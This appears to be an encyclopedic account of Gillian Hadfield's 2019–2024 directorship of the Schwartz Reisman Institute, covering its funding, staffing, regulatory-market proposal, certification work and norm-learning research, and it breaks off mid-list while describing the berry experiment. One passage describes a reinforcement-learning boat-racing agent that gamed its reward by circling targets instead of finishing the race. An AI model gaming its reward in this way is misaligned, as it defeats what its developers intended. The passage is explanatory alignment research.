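# Gillian Hadfield as inaugural director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2019 to 2024

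## Hadfield's appointment and the building of the institute

Gillian Hadfield, a Canadian economist and legal scholar, was the first director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. The University of Toronto founded the institute in 2019 to study how artificial intelligence and other powerful technologies affect societies, and how societies might govern them. Hadfield ran the institute from July 2019 to December 2023 and held its endowed professorship, the Schwartz Reisman Chair, until June 2024. Much of her work in those years concerned AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with what people want and value. She approached it by studying normative systems, which consist of a group's formal and informal rules and the ways its members judge and punish breaches.

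Hadfield took a bachelor's degree in economics at Queen's University in Ontario, then a law degree and a doctorate in economics at Stanford, and clerked for Chief Judge Patricia Wald on the US Court of Appeals in Washington. She taught at Berkeley, at Toronto in the late 1990s, and then for 17 years at the University of Southern California, before returning to Toronto's law faculty in 2018. According to Vendeville's (2019) *Gillian Hadfield appointed inaugural director of U of T's Schwartz Reisman Institute*, she had long called for reforms to lower fees and other barriers in a legal system where roughly 80 per cent of people who go to court have no lawyer. In her 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*, she broadened this criticism to cover the strain that globalization and digital technology put on law as a whole.

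By 2019 she was also advising OpenAI, the San Francisco AI company, on policy, and was a faculty affiliate of the Vector Institute, an independent AI research institute in Toronto. The university therefore chose a lawyer and economist who already worked with AI researchers.

### The gift and the two posts

The money came from Gerald Schwartz, founder of the private equity firm Onex, and Heather Reisman, founder of the bookseller Indigo. On March 25, 2019, the university announced that the couple's foundation was giving it C$100 million, the largest gift it had ever received. Times Higher Education's *Toronto gets record gift to study artificial intelligence* (2019) put the amount at £57 million.

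Much of the University of Toronto's announcement, *$100-million gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman will power Canadian Innovation* (2019), describes a 750,000-square-foot complex with two towers. The first, with 12 storeys, was for the Vector Institute, the new institute and start-up companies, and the second, with 20, was for laboratories in regenerative medicine, genetics and precision medicine. The gift was also to support the launch of the institute, including a director with a named chair, new fellowships, a research fund, a major international conference and a calendar of talks and workshops. The university did not specify in the announcement how the money would be split between the building and the institute, so the $100 million should not be read as Hadfield's budget.

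The student newspaper, The Varsity, covered the press conference in *U of T receives $100 million donation for innovation advancement* (2019). It quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist who pioneered deep learning, as hoping that the institute would be "the place where deep learning disrupts the humanities." Hadfield thought the influence should run at least as much the other way, with social scientists and humanists shaping how engineers build AI.

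Hadfield's directorship ended four and a half months before the institute's intended home opened. The university planned to start construction in the fall of 2019 and opened the first tower on May 16, 2024, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T celebrates official opening of the Schwartz Reisman Innovation Campus* (2024). Between those dates, the pandemic kept the university working remotely for more than 18 months.

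Goel and Regehr (2019) set out the terms of the appointment in a memo, *Appointment of Professor Gillian Hadfield as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute*. The director would report to both vice-presidents: Vivek Goel, who was responsible for research, innovation and strategic initiatives, and Cheryl Regehr, the provost and the university's chief academic officer. They gave Hadfield both the directorship and the chair for five years, to June 30, 2024. As director she had to build partnerships across faculties, develop programmes, handle external relations, recruit the institute's academic leaders and fellows, and manage its operations and finances. The two posts were separate, and Hadfield kept the chair when Kelly Lyons became interim director in January 2024.

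A Council of Deans, appointed by the university's president, chooses the institute's director, approves its strategy and budget, and meets twice a year. It first met in 2019, when it was called the Steering Committee, to approve Hadfield's appointment. In 2020–21 it had twelve members: the vice-president for research, the provost, the heads of the Mississauga and Scarborough campuses, and eight deans, including those of law and management, the two faculties in which Hadfield was a professor. This is a lot of oversight for a young institute, though it arguably suited one that would depend on professors employed elsewhere in the university.

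Hadfield told Vendeville at the start that it was "a great ambition" that in ten years the institute would "have generated new fields of research". She said she would also judge its success by whether it had really broken down the silos between disciplines. Her model was a fellowship year at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. There she had heard an art historian explain that much of the knowledge needed to build Gothic churches lay in knowing which steps to take in practice, and that it disappeared when the masters stopped building. Hadfield connected this with her own thinking about how economies find and pass on knowledge. In Toronto, she planned to start modestly by finding people who were interested in the approaches of other disciplines and respected them.

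Ten years from 2019 is 2029, twice the length of her term.

### The plan for 2021–24

In June 2021, after consulting the Council of Deans and the university's research division, the Schwartz Reisman Institute published objectives and a way to measure progress towards them. Its *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021) sets out a vision of being the world's leading institute for research and practical solutions that help AI benefit all of humanity. An appendix lists 14 comparable centres, from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. The institute planned to limit its work to AI and other data-driven technologies for its first five years, with biotechnology to follow in the next five.

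Two questions guide the plan. The first is how societies can build the technical, legal and regulatory infrastructure that keeps AI responsible and aligned with human goals, ethics and values. The institute drew a comparison with cars, asking why regulators require seatbelts but not algorithms designed for fairness. The second question is how societies can keep existing legal and regulatory systems from unintentionally or unnecessarily blocking useful AI. Here the institute pointed to health care, where data rules older than mass digitization make it hard to pool the records an AI system could use to learn to diagnose disease.

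The institute attributed both problems to legal systems that grew up around the manufacturing nation-state of the twentieth century and cannot keep up with the speed, complexity and global reach of AI. This argument is close to the subject of Hadfield's *Rules for a Flat World* and probably reflects her influence. The plan's key directions also include regulatory markets, Hadfield's scheme for private regulators to compete under government control.

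Four objectives follow, the first two about research and the other two about policy. The institute attached a performance indicator to each.

| Objective | Indicator | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinarity: more and deeper research across disciplines on AI and society | Number of interdisciplinary publications and grants by Toronto researchers on the institute's topics | Yearly, from a 2018–19 baseline |
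| Field-building: new fields of research in the sciences, social sciences and humanities | Number of novel research domains that Toronto researchers contribute, as judged by a survey of peers | Five to seven years |
| Regulatory innovation: a change in how the world regulates powerful technologies | Number of "Schwartz Reisman-inspired" governance mechanisms that governments, industry or civil society adopt or pilot | Five to seven years |
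| AI for social good: wider benefits across income, class, gender, ethnic and global divides | The same count, limited to mechanisms that specifically support AI for social good | Five to seven years |

The indicators in the table are harder to measure than they appear. The indicator for interdisciplinarity covers researchers across the whole university, so it could rise for reasons unrelated to the institute. For field-building, the objective closest to Hadfield's ambition of 2019, the institute said it would use a peer survey to judge success, but under "methodology" it listed a different method, an analysis of publications and grants. The last two indicators overlap, since one pilot scheme could count towards both, and the count depends heavily on who decides what the institute "inspired". Three of the four indicators were not due until five to seven years after the plan's date, in 2026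 to 2028, well after Hadfield had left both posts.

The plan lists new fields the institute was considering, including the structure and behaviour of human normative systems (Hadfield's own subject), the meaning of responsibility and fairness in autonomous systems, the nature of artificial cognition, what makes the public accept decisions by algorithm, and human rights for people who live partly in digital spaces.

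A second set of measures came from the agreement with the donors, and these were mostly simple counts:

- 50 papers and one book a year by affiliated scholars within the first three years, with at least 10 of the publications joining an author from the social sciences or humanities to one from the sciences. By the tenth year the yearly number was to grow by 35 per cent (the plan has "to 35 per cent", presumably a slip).
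- 25 affiliated scholars at first, and 50 within ten years.
- Outside funding of $1 million a year by the third year, $1.5 million by the end of the sixth and $2 million by the end of the tenth.
- One new course a year.
- Six international speakers a year, with an average audience of 100, and 50 local events with an average of 50.
- An international conference with 300 registrants a year, and 500 by the fifth year.

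These targets are easier to check than the institute's own indicators, but also easier to meet without changing much, since a professor who already publishes and wins grants adds to the totals by becoming an affiliate. In early 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute's team page listed more than 60 faculty affiliates, exceeding the ten-year goal for scholars in about half the time. That is good evidence of wide interest around the university, but weaker evidence of new research, because affiliation did not require anyone to change fields.

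### Research leads, fellows and staff

The institute grew mainly by giving roles to people the university already employed. On March 26, 2020, it named eight research leads, who were to form its core intellectual leadership and set a research agenda with Hadfield (University of Toronto Faculty of Law, 2020). They were Lisa Austin (law), David Lie (electrical and computer engineering), Peter Loewen (political science), Sheila McIlraith (computer science), Jennifer Nagel (philosophy), Toniann Pitassi (computer science), Denis Walsh (philosophy and the history of science) and Wendy Wong (political science). All eight were already Toronto professors, and several had built large reputations before joining the institute. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Canadian courts, including the Supreme Court, had cited Austin's work on privacy, and Lie's research on trusted hardware had inspired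 technology that secures mobile payments.

For the first several months, the leads met regularly to discuss how each saw the problems of AI and to learn to translate the jargon of their own disciplines into words the others could follow. The institute then appointed its first affiliates, aiming to cover many disciplines.

Fellowships brought in younger people. The first cohort, for 2020–21, had four faculty fellows and 15 graduate fellows, whose projects ranged from algorithmic bias to religion in online subcultures, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Announcing the inaugural cohort of Schwartz Reisman faculty and graduate fellows*. The 2023 cohort had four faculty fellows on two-year terms and 16 graduate fellows on one-year terms. By spring 2024 the institute had awarded more than 100 fellowships since 2020, worth more than $1 million. The average was roughly $10,000, enough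 to supplement a salary or stipend but far too little to replace one. The institute's *Call for Faculty Fellows 2023–2025* allowed faculty to spend the money on such things as trainees, data collection, computing or release from teaching. Its *Call for Graduate Fellows 2023–2024* required graduate fellows to attend a weekly cohort meeting and build a workshop together.

Small grants can still matter, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Inaugural SRI Faculty Fellows build bridges between disciplines* gives some idea of what the first four bought:

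- Kristen Bos, who studies Indigenous science and technology, paid for two community researchers to work on making industry-reported pollution data useful to the people living near the plants.
- Aleksandar Nikolov, a computer scientist, worked on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding one person's data to a data set puts that person at little extra risk. Most privacy law is concerned instead with whether someone can pick an individual out of published data. Nikolov wrote about the mismatch with Austin, Lie and the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot, and the group took the paper to a conference of privacy law scholars in 2021.
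- Nisarg Shah, also a computer scientist, published 13 papers on voting and algorithmic fairness, and studied how residents can best vote on the use of a public budget.
- Karina Vold, a philosopher, published five papers and used time that the fellowship paid for to apply for a federal research grant.

Nikolov's project is probably the best example of what Hadfield hoped for, since neither the lawyers nor the computer scientists could have written that paper alone. It is harder to say how much of Shah's or Vold's work would have appeared anyway.

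The institute made fewer new hires, and most of the senior ones held management roles. Ron Bodkin came from Google as engineering lead in August 2020, in a joint appointment that also made him vice-president of AI engineering and chief information officer at the Vector Institute (Vector Institute, 2020). Miyo Yamashita, a former managing partner at the consulting firm Deloitte, then became director of strategy and operations. In February 2022 the institute hired Monique Crichlow as executive director, in charge of strategic operations and outside engagement (Canadian Healthcare Technology, *New executive director at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, 2022). Crichlow came from Indoc Research, a not-for-profit research organization, and before that had led strategic projects at Compute Ontario, which coordinates supercomputing for researchers. By early 2024 the institute also had three postdoctoral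 fellows: Hayane Dahmen in economic law, Toryn Klassen in computer science, and Atrisha Sarkar in game theory and AI safety.

By then, only Lie of the eight original research leads still had that title. Loewen and McIlraith had become associate directors, and Austin, Pitassi, Walsh and Wong were faculty affiliates. The institute no longer listed Nagel. The six newer leads were Ashton Anderson and Shah from computer science, Beth Coleman from science and technology studies, the economist Avi Goldfarb, the legal scholar Anna Su, and Vold. Shah and Vold had both started as faculty fellows in 2020. Crichlow was still on the leadership team, but Bodkin and Yamashita were not.

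### Seminars, teaching and the opinion survey

The institute's most regular activity was a weekly seminar, which started in 2020 and met online during the pandemic. Speakers from well outside Toronto included the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Shannon Vallor, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Arvind Narayanan, and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind. The institute posted the recordings on YouTube.

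The format of the institute's academic conference, Absolutely Interdisciplinary, followed directly from the first objective of the plan. In each session, a moderator brought together a leading technical researcher in AI and someone from another field to discuss a question they shared. For the first conference, the institute chose the young fields of computational ethics, cooperative AI (how AI systems can work together with each other and with people) and the evolution of collective intelligence, along with the better established study of fairness in machine learning. The third, in 2023, had 23 speakers from fields as far apart as computer science and literature, according to the University of Toronto's *Schwartz Reisman Institute*. Hadfield was among the speakers announced for the fourth, in May 2024, by which time she was no longer director.

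Hadfield's colleagues led the institute's largest projects in teaching and public opinion. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative adds ethics modules to ordinary undergraduate computer science courses and pairs them with the technical material. McIlraith, Diane Horton, David Liu and Steven Coyne led it as a joint venture of the computer science department and the institute, in association with the philosophy department. In spring 2024 the institute said the initiative reached thousands of students a year and expected it to cover every computer science undergraduate at the university by 2025. Pilots had begun in statistics, geography, and ecology and evolutionary biology. The four leaders won the university's Northrop Frye Award for the initiative in 2024. It probably reached more people than anything else the institute helped to start, and it is their achievement more than Hadfield's.

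Loewen led the survey, called Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence, which the institute ran with his Policy, Elections, and Representation Lab at Toronto's Munk School. In 2023 the team surveyed people in 21 countries in 12 languages. It collected more than 23,000 responses, an average of about 1,100 per country, which is enough to compare national attitudes, a main aim of the survey. The questions covered general attitudes to AI as well as ChatGPT, justice, consumer behaviour and work. The institute scheduled the full report for early May 2024, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI was to include some of the findings in its 2024 *AI Index Report*.

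## Regulatory markets, certification and the adviser role at OpenAI

Hadfield's best-developed idea under the institute's objective of regulatory innovation was the regulatory market, in which companies must buy oversight from private regulators licensed by a government. She worked out how to apply it to AI while advising OpenAI. Her curriculum vitae lists her as senior policy advisor there from 2018 to 2023, while her Johns Hopkins University faculty biography gives 2019 to 2023. Neither describes her duties or pay, but the CV lists talks at OpenAI on the study of human norms (2019) and regulating AI (2021), and papers with OpenAI staff on cooperation between AI developers (2019) and the economic effects of AI that writes code (2022).

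Hadfield released the proposal in December 2019 as a preprint with Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) built on a model from Hadfield's *Rules for a Flat World*. She had presented the core idea before her OpenAI role, in an October 2016 talk at the University of Chicago on "competitive approved private regulators".

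### How a regulatory market works

Governments mostly regulate by command and control, which means they write detailed rules for companies and punish those that break them. Clark and Hadfield think this is too slow for AI and that governments lack the money and engineers to keep up. As a rough indication, they note that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion.

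The usual alternative is self-regulation. When Europe created a right to have outdated personal information removed from search results, for example, it left Google to judge the requests, and by 2016 Google's internal panels were handling close to 600 a day. Google had the staff to do this, but nobody had elected it to decide what the public may find. A regulatory market is meant to keep the private money and skill while leaving the political choices to government. It works in five steps:

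1. Government sets the outcomes it wants, either as numbers (a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as principles (public confidence in road safety).
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Government obliges the companies it wants to regulate to buy the services of a licensed regulator. They can choose which one, and switch, but they cannot go without.
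4. The regulator writes requirements, inspects, and can impose fines. It may also build technology for the job, such as software that searches a car maker's driving data for dangerous behaviour.
5. Government audits the results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because the licence fixes the level of protection for all of them. The design depends largely on government enforcing that level, so that a regulator can win clients only by finding cheaper ways to reach it. Otherwise, the easiest way to be cheaper is to check less.

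### The drone example

Clark and Hadfield worked through the case of adversarial attacks on commercial drones. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an AI system's input that causes an error. In a well-known example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would not notice, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with near certainty. Attackers can do this without access to the model, and sometimes by changing only physical objects in front of the camera.

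In the example, an aviation agency or a city government sets the goal, such as a limit on how often attacks succeed against drones in use. Drone makers, delivery firms and suppliers of the software must sign up with a licensed regulator. The regulator could keep a secret collection of attack types and test each client's model against it, so that the client cannot prepare for the test. It could also help with adversarial training, in which developers show a model many such attacks while it is learning.

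That training is expensive and can make a drone worse at its ordinary job, so a regulator that finds a cheaper method, or one that reduces performance less, should gain clients. To keep switching easy, government could require a regulator to hand over a client's test sets and results when the client leaves, and it could cap any one regulator's share of the market. Los Angeles could recognize a licence from San Francisco, so companies wouldn't need a separate regulator in every city.

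Clark and Hadfield suggested two ways to begin. A legislature could create the scheme directly, preferably with a new oversight body, or the drone industry could form a consortium to act as overseer until the method has been shown to work and a public agency can take over. The second route needs no new law to start, but until then the industry would set its own targets, which is the arrangement the proposal is meant to replace.

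### Four precedents

Parts of this scheme already exist elsewhere, and Clark and Hadfield examined two failures and two cases they found more hopeful.

The first failure is credit rating. From the 1930s, US regulators used private ratings to decide which bonds banks could hold, and in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead of the investors who read the ratings. The Securities and Exchange Commission shielded approved agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. In 2008 whole classes of securities fell from the top grade to junk almost overnight. Clark and Hadfield blame the lack of oversight, the dominance of Moody's and S&P, and the reliance of so many financial rules on ratings, which meant no one could credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval.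 They also cite research finding that after errors damaged S&P's reputation, it won back business by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. This should worry supporters of regulatory markets, where companies also pay their inspectors.

The second failure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its safety certification to a unit inside Boeing, whose staff answered to Boeing managers. Government auditors had warned about such delegation for years. In 2015 they reported that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 manufacturer employees who did the agency's work, had reviewed nine of them in a year. An independent regulator would have removed the conflict of interest inside Boeing, as Clark and Hadfield argue, but it would not have fixed the shortage of inspectors.

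Medical device regulation offers a more encouraging example. Under a programme that became fully operational in 2017, a manufacturer pays one approved private auditor, whose report is accepted by Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The governments audit the auditors. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers to 2,711 in about 20 months, and 14 auditing organizations took part. This is good evidence that a global market for private oversight can exist. However, Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to tell whether the programme made devices safer, and its standards are often detailed rules rather than required outcomes.

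The closest match to Clark and Hadfield's scheme is legal services in England and Wales. Since a 2007 law, a public board has approved and overseen the bodies that regulate lawyers, of which there were nine by the time of the paper. New kinds of legal business gained about a third of the market within three to six years. But the regulators barely competed or innovated, because each one covers a professional title, such as solicitor or barrister, and a lawyer cannot easily retrain to get a different regulator. Clark and Hadfield see this as a design mistake that a planned market could avoid. They may be right, but the precedent most like their scheme did not produce the benefit they most wanted from it.

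### Capture, leniency and catastrophe

The most obvious objection is that private regulators will go easy on the companies that pay them. Clark and Hadfield accept that this could happen, and that regulators might even help clients cheat. They reply that government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies, and that rival regulators would have a reason to expose one another. They add that a regulator working in many countries would find it hard to capture all of their governments at once. These points are reasonable, but they all assume a government that can recognize bad results and is willing to revoke a licence. Hadfield and Clark concede in the journal version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), that governments would still need their own technical experts and that the model cannot fix a lack of political will.

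Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) tested part of this problem in *Both Eyes Open* with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the most successful strategies. They simulated 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, and a government outside the game set the incentives. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection tools. The companies see that choice and decide whether to develop AI safely or skip safety work, which is faster but risks a disaster. A company can also choose to act safely only if its regulator has invested in good tools.

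They compared two ways for government to reward regulators. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive always pays, but government takes the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. In their main example, good tools cost the regulator 1 unit and detect unsafe companies 60 per cent of the time, poor tools cost nothing and detect nothing, and the reward is 1.2 units. When companies play conditionally, the regulators earn:

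| Incentive | Regulator with good tools | Regulator with poor tools |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good regulator deters its companies from unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and loses money. Regulators therefore stop investing in the tools, and companies become unsafe again. The vigilant incentive makes investing profitable as long as the reward exceeds the extra cost of the tools. Many regulators then invest, though not all, and unsafe behaviour falls where companies gain from recklessness and society loses.

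Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that inspects companies itself and is just as good at detection. Direct regulation deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies down where society would have gained from the risk. They judged the market better overall when nobody knows how large the risks are. However, they found that overregulation matters much less when a disaster would greatly harm people outside the company. This argument for a market over direct regulation therefore seems to weaken as the possible disaster gets worse.

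The model matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose, so it leaves out the main worry about leniency, which is that companies would pay more for a regulator likely to judge them favourably. Bova and colleagues expect this would happen in a free market. The vigilant incentive also needs public money and a government that monitors AI companies well enough to discover what the regulators missed.

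A government can count drone accidents to compare regulators, but it cannot wait for a catastrophe such as a biological attack to find out which regulator was careless. Hadfield and Clark addressed this problem in 2026 with an example about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Government would license red-teaming companies and set a date by which every developer of the most advanced models must hire one. At first, the licensing standard would be a general principle requiring high confidence that the model does not make it easier for non-state groups to produce dangerous toxins. A group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and add firmer measures as the science improved.

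This is workable, but much less simple than the drone case, because the outcome is now an expert judgement about something that has not happened. Few companies build the most advanced models, and Hadfield and Clark themselves say that regulating only two or three companies would provide too little business to support competing regulators. They also do not present the scheme as complete protection, and say that models whose weights anyone can download will need additional tools.

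### Advising a company that would be regulated

A regulatory market for AI would regulate OpenAI, so Hadfield was designing rules for an industry while advising one of its leading companies. She and Clark disclosed their OpenAI affiliations on the first page of the 2019 preprint, which also lists Hadfield's posts at the institute, the Vector Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In April 2023, BNN Bloomberg, a Canadian business channel, identified her as an OpenAI adviser in the title of an interview about AI regulation.

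The proposal would put OpenAI under compulsory outside oversight, and Clark and Hadfield reject self-regulation because it lacks political accountability. But they also suggest that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could become a start-up selling regulatory services, on the fair grounds that most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. Some of the first private regulators would then be inspecting their former colleagues, and Clark and Hadfield list overlapping professional networks among the ways that companies capture regulators. This does not show that OpenAI influenced the design, but it is why the affiliation matters to a reader. The author note in the 2026 article gives Johns Hopkins and the Vector Institute for Hadfield and Anthropic for Clark, so a reader has to look up the preprint to learn that both had worked with OpenAI.

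### The certification project

Certification was the more modest and immediate project. It needs no new law, because a company can voluntarily have an independent body confirm that its AI system meets a published standard. In late 2020 the Schwartz Reisman Institute announced a partnership with the non-profit AI Global, later renamed the Responsible AI Institute, to create "a globally recognized certification mark" for responsible AI. The World Economic Forum was to help bring in companies, governments and researchers. Hadfield said the initiative was meant to be the first accredited third-party certification for AI systems.

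The partners planned to define the requirements, find accreditation bodies to validate the programme, design a method for independent auditors, and then test it on uses of AI in several sectors and regions. They gave themselves 12 to 18 months, with global workshops in May and November 2021.

Hadfield co-chaired the working group from 2020 to 2024. Its report came out in April 2024, about two years after the original timetable was due to end. Arai and Jankovic summarized the report's four recommendations in *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*. Governments should set the objectives and pay for some of the work, because standards committees should not decide what society wants. Governments and large companies should create demand, for instance by preferring certified systems when they buy AI. Everyone involved should help build the missing foundations, and then move quickly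 to improve on them.

The missing foundations included clear standards to certify AI systems against, standardized impact assessments, and internationally recognized documents to support certification. The working group also wanted certificates to cover products as well as management systems. A management-system certificate is a weaker guarantee because it confirms only that a company has suitable procedures. Hadfield and Clark similarly complain that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a business to have objectives such as fairness but lets the business decide what fairness means and how to measure it.

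The first step in the 2020 plan was to define the requirements for certification. In 2024 the working group was still calling for standards to certify against, so the globally recognized mark remained a goal. Arai and Jankovic make recommendations but report no findings from the cross-sector trials that the partners had promised. Their report differs from the product the institute announced, though it may well be useful to whoever builds such a system.

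The Rockefeller Foundation gave the Schwartz Reisman Institute $210,000 in 2020 and $350,000 in 2021 for work on AI governance. This work included a six-week series of workshops meant to prepare three to five governance projects for launch, according to the institute's *A solutions-oriented workshop series*. The institute's *Solutions* credits the wider initiative with several prototypes, including Stanford's AI Audit Challenge.

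### Where the idea stands

On April 15, 2024, the institute brought together 33 experts from across North America to work out how a government could set up a regulatory market. Hadfield, no longer director, presented the idea. The institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports that participants found that governments lacked clear goals for safe AI and the expertise to oversee private regulators, that the market lacked licensing and insurance systems, and that someone had to run pilot projects.

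The institute nevertheless said the question was no longer whether the model could work but how. Its Canadian example was an evaluation of a customer service tool by the telecoms company TELUS and an outside firm, Armilla AI. They checked the tool's performance, robustness, bias and fairness in two languages. The exercise was useful and shows that companies will sometimes pay for independent testing. But no government had set the outcomes, licensed Armilla or required TELUS to take part, so the evaluation tested little of what distinguishes a regulatory market.

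In their 2026 journal article, Hadfield and Clark focused the argument on two deficits. Laws on AI have a "technical deficit" because they require fairness or robustness without defining either in terms an engineer could test. China has gone further than most in setting testable requirements. One of its standards requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. Western governments mostly leave such details to industry standards bodies, which creates a "democratic deficit" because unelected engineers then decide what counts as discrimination.

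They also worked out how the proposal would operate across countries. In their example, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat different groups equally. Some inspect the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of people, like juries. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts, and a company picks one licensed in the countries where it wants to sell. Governments would not have to agree on a common standard, and Hadfield and Clark think the United States and China are unlikely to do so. They kept the credit rating agencies and Boeing as warnings, but left out the medical device audits and the English legal regulators. Their survey of AI law in the European Union, the United States, Britain and China describes no working regulatory market.

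Several American proposals resemble the idea to different degrees. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, called in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies, and Hadfield and Clark cite this as a sign that industry is ready. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 resembles the idea fairly loosely. It recommended support for an "AI evaluations ecosystem" but would not oblige companies to buy anything from a licensed evaluator. Hadfield and Clark do not claim to have influenced the plan.

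Hadfield is linked to the later proposals through Fathom, an AI policy non-profit where she has been a senior advisor since 2025. In March 2026 she gave a keynote in London on "independent verification organizations", briefed Canadian officials on regulatory markets, and joined a panel for the technology committee of the Ohio House of Representatives. More than six years after the preprint, legislators and officials were willing to hear the case, though these meetings fell short of a pilot.

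## Research on how machines learn human norms, and the Vector Institute chair

Hadfield's work on regulatory markets concerns governing AI companies through licences and audits. Her other main line of research is on how AI systems could learn what a community accepts when nobody has written the rules down. She needed computer scientists for this research. Hadfield said in Patel's (2025) *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* that she had moved back to Toronto in 2018 because she was starting to work on AI and could affiliate with the Vector Institute. She also said that she does not code, but has students and postdoctoral fellows who can build the simulations while she discusses the design and assesses the results.

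In 2022 the research organization CIFAR named Hadfield one of eight new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. She was the first social scientist affiliated with the Vector Institute to receive one, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Director Gillian Hadfield named Canada CIFAR AI Chair*. The award gives professors long-term funding for their own research and for training students, and is meant to bring leading AI researchers to Canada and keep them there. Unlike the privately endowed Schwartz Reisman Chair, it is part of a national programme, which CIFAR runs under Canada's AI strategy. Twenty-three University of Toronto researchers held a CIFAR chair at the time. Hadfield held hers until 2025.

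### Why no reward is complete

The research began before Hadfield held either chair. She was still at the University of Southern California when she wrote her first paper on the subject with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist then at Berkeley. It was published in conference proceedings in 2019. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from reinforcement learning, in which developers train an AI system with a reward function, a formula that scores each action in each situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race.

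OpenAI could have fixed that reward, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that developers can't, in general, fix rewards this way. Economists reached the same conclusion about contracts decades ago. People who write a contract can't foresee every event, and thinking through and drafting each clause costs money. Courts can't verify some of the facts that matter, and sometimes the parties would rather leave a question open until they know more. Each of these reasons has a parallel in AI. For example, a fact that no court can verify resembles a goal that no known technique can teach a machine to recognize.

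Adding more rewards can also make things worse. Economists have shown that teachers paid by test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a strong reward for speed could outweigh a self-driving car's weaker and less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers.

People manage with incomplete contracts because they share norms. Suppose a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room, and one day a vase is in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract also omits vases walks around it, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

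The right answer also depends on the setting. Nobody may care about the vase if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but the patients will care very much if they believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want a system that can predict which actions a community would punish, whatever its norms are, and treat those actions as undesirable. They consider programming in a list of norms as impossible as writing a complete contract. They see their approach as different from learning people's preferences, because norms belong to groups rather than individuals.

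This is a good account of why the mover behaves better than the robot, but it was a research proposal with no working system. Getting a robot to act on its predictions is also harder than it looks, because a robot does not fear losing its job. Developers would have to penalise it for actions it expects people to condemn. They would have to design that penalty as another part of the robot's reward, and it would work only as well as the robot's predictions.

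### Silly rules

A machine that learns a community's norms will find many that seem to do nothing useful, such as rules about hats or polite greetings. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call these "silly rules", rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. They found that silly rules made a normative system more robust and better able to adapt when something shook people's confidence in it.

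The reason is that silly rules help show whether a group enforces its rules in general. A newcomer may wait a long time to see how a group treats theft, but will soon see how it treats someone who wears the wrong clothes. In the simulation, silly rules helped individuals judge their group's enforcement more accurately. An AI system that ignored dress codes as irrelevant would lose some of this evidence.

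### The berry experiment

Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell then worked with four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on a second possible benefit of silly rules. They released a first version of the paper in January 2020 as *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. The final version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, appeared in January 2022 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The DeepMind researchers ran the simulations. Hadfield, the only author from the institute, and Hadfield-Menell, who had moved to MIT, helped design the study, analyse the results and write the paper.

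Each simulated population had 12 agents, and eight at a time played in a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 steps. Every agent had its own neural network, knew nothing at the start, and learned to earn points by trial and error. Berries were plentiful and worth 4 points each, but the pink ones were poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate a pink berry and cut the value of its later berries to 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which berry had poisoned it.

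Agents could also hit each other with a "punishing beam", which normally cost the punisher 20 points and the target 35. But when an agent ate a forbidden berry, the other agents saw it change colour, and whoever punished it made a net gain of 15 points. The experiment compared three conditions:

- **No rules:** no berry was forbidden, so punishing never paid.
- **Important rule:** the poisonous berry was forbidden.
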